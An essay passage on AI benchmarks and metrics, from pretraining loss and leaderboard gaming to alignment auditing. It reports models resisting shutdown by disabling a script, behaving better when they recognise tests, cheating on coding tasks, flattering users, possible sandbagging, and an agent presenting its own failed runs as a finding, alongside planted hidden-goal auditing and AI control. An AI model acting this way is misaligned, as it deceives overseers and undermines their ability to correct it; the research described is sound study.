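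- Every team works on the same task with the same shared data.
- The organisers hold back the test data, so nobody can build a system around the answers.
- A program scores every entry by a fixed rule.

Suppose one team thinks a machine must know grammar to transcribe speech, and another thinks statistics are enough. Each submits a system, and the organisers count the words it gets wrong. The funder can then compare the systems without understanding either theory, even if the teams still disagree about language.

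Benchmark scores became a reason to publish or fund some research over other research. In 2012 a neural network made a breakthrough on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and much of the field switched to neural networks. Hurried reviewers also rely on benchmark scores because they are easy to check, so someone with a new approach often has to both introduce the idea and match systems that other people have tuned for years.

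Companies use benchmark scores to sell products. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the model's scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles. But EconoTimes (2026) reports that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. Both results are real, but a buyer who saw only the announcement would not know how much the test setup affected the score.

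### Predicting unseen text

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, before developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and helping users.

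Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm of each, average them and reverse the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77, where a lower loss is better.

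In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses on a fixed set of internal code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%. The improvement is more significant than it sounds, because earlier models already predicted the easy tokens well and much of the remaining loss depends on understanding what the code is for.

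Pretraining loss has survived as a measure for several reasons, although Goodhart's law might lead one to expect it to fail first. Thomas and Uminsky observed that deep learning makes the measure the target by definition, and pretraining optimizes that target harder than any university pushes to raise its paper count.

The cross-entropy loss used to train language models penalizes overconfidence. Suppose one token follows a passage 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it assigns 99% to the first token and 1% to the second, its average loss rises to 1.39. But on a multiple-choice benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, a confident guess can't lower the model's score.

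Developers also measure the loss on text they kept out of training, so memorising old text doesn't help much. Ordinary text draws on so many kinds of knowledge that narrow tricks soon stop helping. The general way to predict text better is to learn more about whatever produced it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and that developers should therefore compare models by loss.

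Loss on a fixed dataset is easy to distort if its users are careless. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being more capable elsewhere. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) therefore could not use this measure to compare models trained on different data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, although the results were noisier.

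Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one model divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, uses many more tokens per word, so comparing losses per token would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead would correct this.

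### What loss leaves out

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with figures that show how much this matters. The table uses the scores reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
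| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone judging OpenAI by loss alone would have missed most of its progress in that period.

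In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 published models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the annual fall in loss grew roughly sevenfold, from about 0.022 between 2022 and early 2026 to about 0.156 from February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

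Neither METR's capability index nor that of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accelerated at the same time. In December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models also differ in how well they use longer answers to work through problems step by step. If OpenAI improved this skill while loss was flat, and reduced loss while the skill was improving less, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

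gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler account of the fall in loss itself: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account the steep line is partly catching up and need not continue. Anthropic's data give some support to this, since its loss kept falling before 2026 and sped up less clearly afterwards. But the two companies measured different text, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The two explanations are also compatible, so the disagreement between loss and the indices doesn't show that either measure is broken.

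### When the score becomes a limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would give developers a reason to keep their measured loss high. They could do that by building a predictor that only looks worse, whereas competing for the lowest loss requires them to build a better one.

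Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that it would be trivial to sabotage on a known dataset. Replying to Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely hurting the abilities people care about. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees similar problems with using it as a limit. Going by the table above, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

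A limit on pretraining would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. This is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task problem, except that effort moves towards the unmeasured task. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those additions would close the largest gap, although each is harder to measure than loss. The long record of loss as a research tool is weak evidence of how well it would work as the basis for a rule, because developers have never had a reason to make their loss look worse.

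### Testing in private and publishing the best

Benchmarks can mislead even when the scoring is honest. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that undisclosed private testing had benefited a handful of providers. In the most extreme case, Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

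Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that each score contains normally distributed noise. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about two standard deviations of that noise above its true level, while a rival that tests only one version gets no such boost. This is regressional Goodhart, and retesting the winner on fresh votes would remove it. A company with many private trials can also learn what voters like and adjust its model to suit them, and fresh votes would not remove that advantage.

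### Saturation and replacement

Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score 97%, and a system that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors. Well before that point, the remaining differences between the best systems are too small to mean much. Akhtar and colleagues studied sixty language-model benchmarks in 2026. Lotfi and colleagues summarise the study as showing that saturation has become the norm, and complain that researchers respond by writing new benchmarks instead of asking whether benchmarks are the right way to judge progress.

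Benchmarks can become saturated quickly. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated 14 months after launching it in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

AI systems were solving famous open problems in the same months, so the rising score, unlike a gamed paper count, reflected a real ability. The test had become too easy to measure further progress. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes its replacement, a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. This avoids a common weakness of benchmarks, leaked answers, because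 nobody had the answers. But published solutions will gradually turn the open problems into ordinary ones, and mathematicians still had to choose which problems were significant.

METR faced the same pressure but had a better unit of measurement. It times skilled people on its tasks, then uses those times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum. The method still needs tasks that the model often fails, because without them the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks METR has tested.

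METR introduced harder tasks as models outgrew the old ones. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also finds that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation, and it tracks models' progress on work that is hard to score.

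METR can compare new models with old ones because it keeps the same unit. The comparison assumes that an hour of human work on the new tasks is about as demanding for an AI as an hour on the old ones. It is also most informative about tasks with checkable answers, which may be the tasks that suit AI best.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes models easy to rank but hides what they are good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Thomas and Uminsky advised people to use several metrics and not combine them into one score, which is useful advice for a programmer choosing between these two models.

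To find out what benchmarks miss, Epoch gave models work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons to expect a gap between performance on this work and benchmark scores: benchmark designers often aim at the limits of current AI instead of human performance, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

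In the October round, Fable 5.1 and Astra both met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that meeting 65% of the criteria still means failing the task, because someone has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

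In November, Epoch tested six models, including the successors to both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

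A 17-point gap between models that tie on the index is good evidence that the index leaves out something employers care about. It is weaker evidence that Fable is the better worker in general, because the tasks came from one small organisation with its own idea of good work, and the previous versions had tied three weeks earlier. The exercise is also hard to repeat at scale because an expert has to read every research plan, whereas a program can score a benchmark overnight.

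Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered is sensible for finding out what AI still can't do, but if Epoch keeps doing so, the average score will understate progress.

### Ideas that lose on today's tests

So far the complaint has been that benchmarks measure AI systems badly. Lotfi and colleagues make a different one: even good benchmarks may damage research by starving ideas whose use appears later. They borrow a term from biology, "exaptation", for a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for example, became part of the middle ear. The argument runs roughly as follows:

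1. Some ideas turn out to be most valuable for a purpose that nobody had in mind at first.
2. They can serve that purpose only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime.
3. A benchmark rewards usefulness for a purpose that people can already specify.
4. When benchmarks dominate publication and funding, fewer of these ideas survive.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Lotfi and colleagues support it by describing how benchmark culture favours people with a lot of computing power and engineering help, and steers them towards problems where they can make steady, visible gains. An established method has years of tuning and specialised software behind it, and anyone proposing a new one has to reproduce much of that work before a comparison is fair. Novelty search, discussed earlier, addresses a similar worry by rewarding difference instead of performance.

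Their historical examples support the first two steps much better than the fourth.

| Idea | Later use | Did benchmarks hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Training neural networks | No. Sales for computer graphics paid for them, and ImageNet revealed their new value |
| U-Net, a 2015 design for analysing medical images | Generating images | No. It won a cell-tracking competition in its first year |
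| Generative adversarial networks (2014), which pit two networks against each other | A new family of image generators | Hardly. One reviewer had doubts, but the conference accepted the paper |
| Neural machine translation (early versions in 1997) | The standard approach to translation | Possibly, but computing power and data were scarce too |
| LSTM (1997), a network for processing sequences | Voice assistants | Possibly, for the same reason |

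The last two are the strongest cases. Other methods beat neural networks on the tests of the 1990s and 2000s, and researchers moved away from them. More support for neural networks might have led to the breakthrough some years earlier, or it might have paid for many more systems that were too small to work. The history alone doesn't show which would have happened.

The timing also weakens the argument. Lotfi and colleagues date the first AI winter to before the benchmark era, so researchers were already abandoning promising ideas when they had no common scores. And a benchmark result revived interest in neural networks in 2012. An automatic score can show that experts were wrong to dismiss an idea, which is harder to show when those experts are the only judges.

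One objection is that benchmark culture can hardly be doing much harm, since it has produced language models, image generators and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmark-driven research mostly developed ideas that came from earlier exploration. Neural networks survived because a few researchers kept working on them through decades of neglect, and the next generation of researchers may have fewer such ideas to build on. This is a fair answer to anyone who gives benchmarks all the credit, but it doesn't show that the supply of new ideas is running out.

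A harder objection is that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, so no evidence could count against the theory. Every example in the paper eventually succeeded. In reply, Lotfi and colleagues compare lost ideas to lost species and say that some narrowing is visible. They cite a study by Klinger and colleagues of about 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stagnated and that research involving companies was less varied than academic research. But they concede that computing costs, the structure of the industry and agreement on methods that work could all have contributed. A field may also narrow because it has found something better.

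Lotfi and colleagues' final argument is that if they are mistaken, supporting more work that scores badly on benchmarks will waste some money, but if they are right, the field may be filtering out what it most needs. This justifies only modest protection for such work, since the same reasoning would support almost any neglected idea. They accept that some protected work will fail, and they propose supporting it for a limited period and then checking what became of it. Funders who did this could also compare the protected projects with similar ones they turned down, and begin to learn how often ideas that score badly on today's benchmarks become useful later.

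## Whether alignment research should adopt progress metrics

Alignment researchers have no metric comparable to pretraining loss. Architecture designers can train two models with the same computing budget and see which one predicts text better. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls fields like architecture design "numbers-go-up" fields because their researchers agree that improving a certain number probably counts as progress. Marks proposes such a metric for one part of alignment research.

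His reason is that alignment researchers struggle to explain what they are trying to do. AI models sometimes cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users. A program that caught the cheating would be useful, but many alignment researchers treat cheating and flattery as test cases for a more general solution. If a method fixed one and not the other, they might not agree that it was progress.

Marks thinks this vagueness is harmful. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money. Most researchers end up deferring to a few prominent ones, who disagree with one another and may be wrong. Researchers also get little feedback on a project until the paper is out and colleagues like it or don't.

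### Finding planted flaws

The proposal concerns alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI model for worrying goals or habits. It builds on experiments by Marks's team at Anthropic, which worked roughly like this:

1. Researchers give a model a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.
2. An AI agent that has not been told about the flaw investigates the model and reports what it finds.
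3. The researchers repeat the audit many times with different sets of tools, and count how often the agent succeeds with each set.

Under this proposal, auditing researchers would build tools that raise the agent's success rate on a standard set of flawed models, or testbeds. Suppose the agent finds the flaw in one of these models in 30 of 100 audits without a new tool and in 45 of 100 with it. The tool adds 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. More audits would shrink the margin, but only for the tool's effect on that one model.

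In the Anthropic experiments, the tools that seemed to help most were interpretability tools, which reveal something about what happens inside a model, and a tool that searches the training data by meaning. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. The search tool's result is less impressive because the researchers had created the flaw by training the model on documents that more or less described the flaw, so an agent with a good search tool could read the answer. Developers looking for an accidental flaw can't count on finding a description of it.

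A big advantage of planting flaws is that the researchers know what there is to find. If they plant five flaws and the agent reports four, of which three are real, 75% of its reports are correct and it has found 60% of the flaws. With an ordinary model, people can check the agent's reports but can't calculate the share of flaws it found, which matters more for safety.

Marks claims only that the metric has the "right shape". In August 2025 researchers had just one high-quality testbed for open-ended audits, so his team had to develop and test the agent on the same model. Building that flawed model had taken 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks guessed that he could make another in 1.5 to 3. Researchers who know the answer can also accidentally reveal it to the agent. Most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, so a prompt that happens to mention sabotage makes a model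 that sabotages much easier to catch.

A more serious risk is that the tools will work only on planted flaws. Marks suggests also testing agents on models whose flaws were discovered after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on tasks, and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. This would help, but it covers only flaws that people noticed. A newer agent's training data may also include descriptions of those flaws.

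Other alignment researchers raised further problems in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt, who liked the proposal, worried that the testbeds would not resemble the cases he fears most. Models at the time were bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor could often catch them by talking to them in clever ways, which he does not expect to work in those cases. A tool might also make up for an AI agent's weaknesses but do little for a human auditor.

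Fabien Roger thought that building good flawed models was the hard and valuable part, and that a continuous score mattered less. He expected most auditing methods to succeed on a given model nearly always or almost never. With ten testbeds, a tool that takes one flaw from never found to always found would raise the average success rate by 10 points, and so would a tool that raises the rate on all ten from 50% to 60%. Roger would value the first tool far more. Marks took the continuous score more seriously. He also pointed out that human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas a researcher can start a fresh AI agent as often as they like. Publishing the results for every testbed would meet most of Roger's objection, since people could see which flaws each tool had found.

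### What divides Ngo and Marks

The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected the idea of adopting progress metrics for alignment research. In his view, great science produces new concepts, and nobody can score a new set of concepts against the old one. He thinks the alignment problem exists largely because machine learning researchers focused on improving scores instead of explaining how artificial minds work. He believes alignment researchers should supply those explanations, so making their field more like the rest of machine learning would take them in the wrong direction.

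Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. In 1945, physicists made a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible, which proved that they understood the atom. He also argued that Ngo's complaint, if correct, counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a numerical metric.

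Ngo accepted part of this. He thinks that researchers should keep track of unsolved problems, but that nobody can predict which ones a great theory will solve. He argues that working out beforehand which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would explain is about as hard as inventing the theory. His argument resembles Lehman and Stanley's about stepping stones, and it has the same weakness, because it also draws on famous successes.

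Mercury's orbit is an example that supports both of them. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers could then judge a new theory by how much it reduced this discrepancy. They first tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan and spent decades looking for. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the whole discrepancy in 1915, which was strong evidence for the theory, as Marks would expect. But the discrepancy had been a poor guide to what to work on, because the obvious way to reduce it was to add a planet.

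Ngo also denied that most of the drawbacks Marks listed are drawbacks. He thinks newcomers ought to be unsure what to do because the field is confusing, and he wants them to learn to judge research for themselves instead of optimizing someone else's proxy. He argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks said he strongly agreed, and that he was proposing a particular metric, not asking people to introduce metrics in general. He had arrived at it after several technical advances and a lot of thought about what auditing is.

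A metric is worse than none only if it is misleading, not just imprecise, because a funder who picks proposals using a noisy score still does better than one who picks at random. Ngo believes that any proxy for alignment people design now will be misleading, because they don't yet understand the problem. Marks believes that researchers understand auditing well enough to design a good proxy, even if they don't understand alignment as a whole.

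That is partly a factual question that auditors could test. They could rank their tools by success on planted flaws, use all of them on new models before release, and see whether the highest-ranked tools also find the most flaws that later prove real. A strong relationship would support Marks. If there were no relationship, the score would be a bad metric by the standard both men accept. The test would take a year or two and would still miss any flaw that nobody discovers.

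Ngo's historical argument is also weaker against a metric for auditing than against one for all of alignment. Auditing is a practical job, like looking for tumours, and radiologists can compare scanners without a theory of cancer. A commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* made a similar point, calling alignment an engineering goal with a science project attached. The commenter also argued that if alignment work is hard to check, people have to rely more on the opinions of a few leaders, and that a shared test would make them less dependent on those leaders.

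The comparison with doctors fails in one respect, because a model, unlike a tumour, could learn how it is being examined. Another commenter would hesitate to trust a new model that passed an audit even if the auditors had found every planted flaw, because a capable system working against them would exploit whatever they can't see. This is the adversarial version of Goodhart's law, with the model as the adversary. Better scores on today's testbeds are weak evidence about that case unless somebody builds flawed models that are good at hiding their flaws.

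A third commenter distinguished metrics that guide research now from metrics that still work when developers face a dangerous system. AI control, a neighbouring field, aims to stop an AI from doing harm even if it is trying to. The commenter thought control had a particular advantage with the second kind of metric. One likely reason is that control researchers can tell a model to attack and count how often it gets past their defences, without having to determine its goals. But another participant noted that these counts are less informative if a model deliberately underperforms on the test.

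### Sparse autoencoders and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain what models do by studying their internal workings, reached a conclusion close to Marks's after working with a misleading metric. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering models and would choose more practical problems and measure its progress on them.

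The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. While a language model reads a word, its internal activity at any one point is a list of thousands of numbers, which mean nothing to a person individually. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild that list, x, by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that pattern at the moment. Nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Paris or a mistake in some code. In a common version, training minimises:

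(size of the error in x)² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, the second rewards using few patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers therefore compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activity with a given number of patterns.

Suppose one autoencoder uses 50 patterns at a time and leaves 20% of the activity unexplained, and a new design uses the same number and leaves 15%. The new design is better on this measure, but nobody knew what the extra 5 points would make possible. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic. The measure also doesn't capture whether the patterns mean anything. The team found designs that improved the score and showed that the method still worked on large models, but felt that in the first six months it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders would make models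 understandable.

The team learned more from trying to use sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from readable patterns would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it has information about a particular person. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

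It now recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, and then a proxy task, something concrete that people can do with today's models. It considers a proxy task good if success would make you more confident of progress towards the North Star. Reconstruction accuracy fails this test because the team could not name a goal that a slightly lower error would bring closer. Finding a hidden goal in a model is a better proxy task. A proxy task can also be a prediction about what a model will do, as long as the prediction could turn out wrong.

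One of the team's investigations shows how simple such a prediction can be. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like an attempt to survive. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, a clearer instruction should end the behaviour. When they told the model that shutting down took priority over everything else, it complied every time. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this instruction.

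The test leaves a lot to judgment, because it depends on what would change a researcher's mind, and researchers who have spent a year on a method are easily persuaded. The team recognizes that Goodhart's law applies here too, and gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss every lie from a model that doesn't write down its intent. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to replace the task when they do.

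Some critics replied that people who have to justify their work by its expected usefulness will miss the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could not have said what mechanics would be good for. One critic complained that much of the safety field no longer tries to solve alignment and settles for small reductions in risk. Others answered that most progress comes from small steps, and that they don't expect anyone to "solve" alignment.

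The team concedes that the largest breakthroughs may come from undirected curiosity, and it wants part of the field to work that way. But it believes too many interpretability researchers already do, though it admits this is hard to measure. It also allows for exploratory projects, in which researchers follow whatever interests them for about two weeks before looking for a task that would show they have found something real.

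That rule puts the proxy task at the end of the search, where the example of Mercury suggests it belongs. But two weeks is very short for a new theory, and the team accepts that some research needs longer. Jack Lindsey, who leads a successful interpretability group at Anthropic, also uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and finds them less helpful along the way. The sparse autoencoder work is good evidence that researchers can stay busy improving a score without learning whether their method is useful. It is weaker evidence that curiosity is to blame, because the researchers were following a metric at the time.

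### When the model recognises the test

A better safety score can also mean that a test has stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. This was partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved especially well when it recognised one.

Lindsey's team checked this by changing the model's internal activity. In the basic form of the technique, researchers record the activity while a model reads text that looks like a test, record it again for text that doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that roughly represents "this is a test". They then subtract a multiple of this vector from the model's activity as it runs. When the team partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of the tests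 this way, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

Running more ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. If a model behaves well in each of 300 tests, statisticians can usually conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. But this assumes the model behaves the same way outside the tests. If it doesn't, 3,000 clean results would only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

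The experiment shows that the 0% was misleading, but it doesn't establish the model's true rate of misbehaviour, partly because the scenarios in such tests are artificial. The suppression was also only partial, so the rate without any awareness of testing could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because the vector might contain something related to bad behaviour and so cause some of what the researchers saw. Google DeepMind's researchers, who cite the case as a success for practical interpretability, raise this possibility but think it unlikely. Researchers can check for it by subtracting other vectors of the same size and seeing whether they have a similar effect.

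Sparse autoencoders did no better than this fairly simple technique, although researchers had hoped they would yield cleaner vectors. But the technique is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If developers choose which models to release by how well they behave with the vector subtracted, they will tend to favour models that recognise tests in ways the vector doesn't capture. An AI agent doing alignment research to get a high score could find such models much faster than people would.

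Recognising a test is one of several ways in which a model's general ability can improve its safety scores. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted average that best accounted for the differences between models. It then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many of these benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

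A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A more capable model may give fewer false answers about medicine, for example, which benefits patients whatever the reason. But researchers can't use that benchmark to tell whether safety research is working, because the score would have risen without it. A low correlation doesn't establish that a benchmark measures safety, either, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. To find out what a safety technique adds, researchers can train the same model with and without it. Marks's proposal similarly holds the auditing agent fixed and changes only the tools.

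### Working where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field already pays too much attention to what it can measure. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He claims that they choose easy problems instead of ones that humanity's survival might depend on.

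He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check its answers. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for a job in AI policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even if nobody believes his problem matters more than Alice's.

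Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after a year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results to show. If everyone without results leaves, 5 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from a half to a ninth, although nobody has changed their mind. This is the same mechanism as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, with easy problems in place of careless methods.

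Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. When people first see the real difficulty, they see no way to start on it, turn by reflex to something easier, and justify the switch afterwards. He also suspects that AI companies adopt whichever theory of alignment is most compatible with building AI quickly. As a remedy, he would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD and let them form a community largely separate from the current one.

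Wentworth's selection argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on his low opinion of his colleagues. One researcher wrote that short-term grants, which require visible progress, had delayed a decision to stop pursuing publications. But Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the supporting argument. He also acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones under the selection model.

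Wentworth's psychological explanation is harder to test, because he treats any reason people give for their choices as something they made up later. One hostile reviewer complained about this and argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since working on a problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor use of a career. The reviewer added that most work in any field is bad, and that a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account insightful but doubted that people have to aim directly at the hardest problem, since some can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

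Funders could check the selection argument by asking several experts to rate the difficulty and importance of each project before it starts, then seeing three years later who is still in the field. If people with important but difficult projects had mostly left, funders could offer longer grants that tolerate early failure.

Marks's metric could worsen or ease this problem. It would make it even easier to produce visible results, which would favour people who build auditing tools over people who think about problems with no testbed. But it would also show whether Bob's results are useful. At present, a paper that reports progress on a measure its authors designed can look as good as one that helps an auditor find a hidden flaw.

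### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Even a metric that tracked real progress could make the world more dangerous, according to an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to grasp or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem is visibly unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems. On this view, work on highly legible problems may do no good or even cause harm, and making an obscure problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it.

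The argument depends on whether leaders wait. Suppose a powerful AI is safe only if researchers solve two problems, one visible and one hidden. Without extra work, they will solve the visible problem in year 6 and have a 10% chance each year of solving the hidden one. Extra work could either let them solve the visible problem in year 4 or raise their yearly chance of solving the hidden one to 15%. The table gives the chance that both problems are solved when developers release the AI.

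| Where the extra work goes | Developers wait until the visible problem is solved | Developers release in year 4 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 47% | 0% |
| The visible problem | 34% | 34% |
| The hidden problem | 62% | 0% |

If developers wait, working on the visible problem lowers the chance of a safe release from 47% to 34%, as Dai predicts. If they don't wait, only work on the visible problem helps. With these numbers, work on the hidden problem is the best choice once the chance that developers will wait exceeds about 55%, but extra work on the visible problem is still better than no extra work until that chance exceeds about 73%.

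Several people who commented on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would delay a release. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make developers release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay a release. This keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion, because there may be few such problems. OpenAI's temporary restriction of Astra is an intermediate case, because the company blocked the dangerous abilities for the release without removing them from the model.

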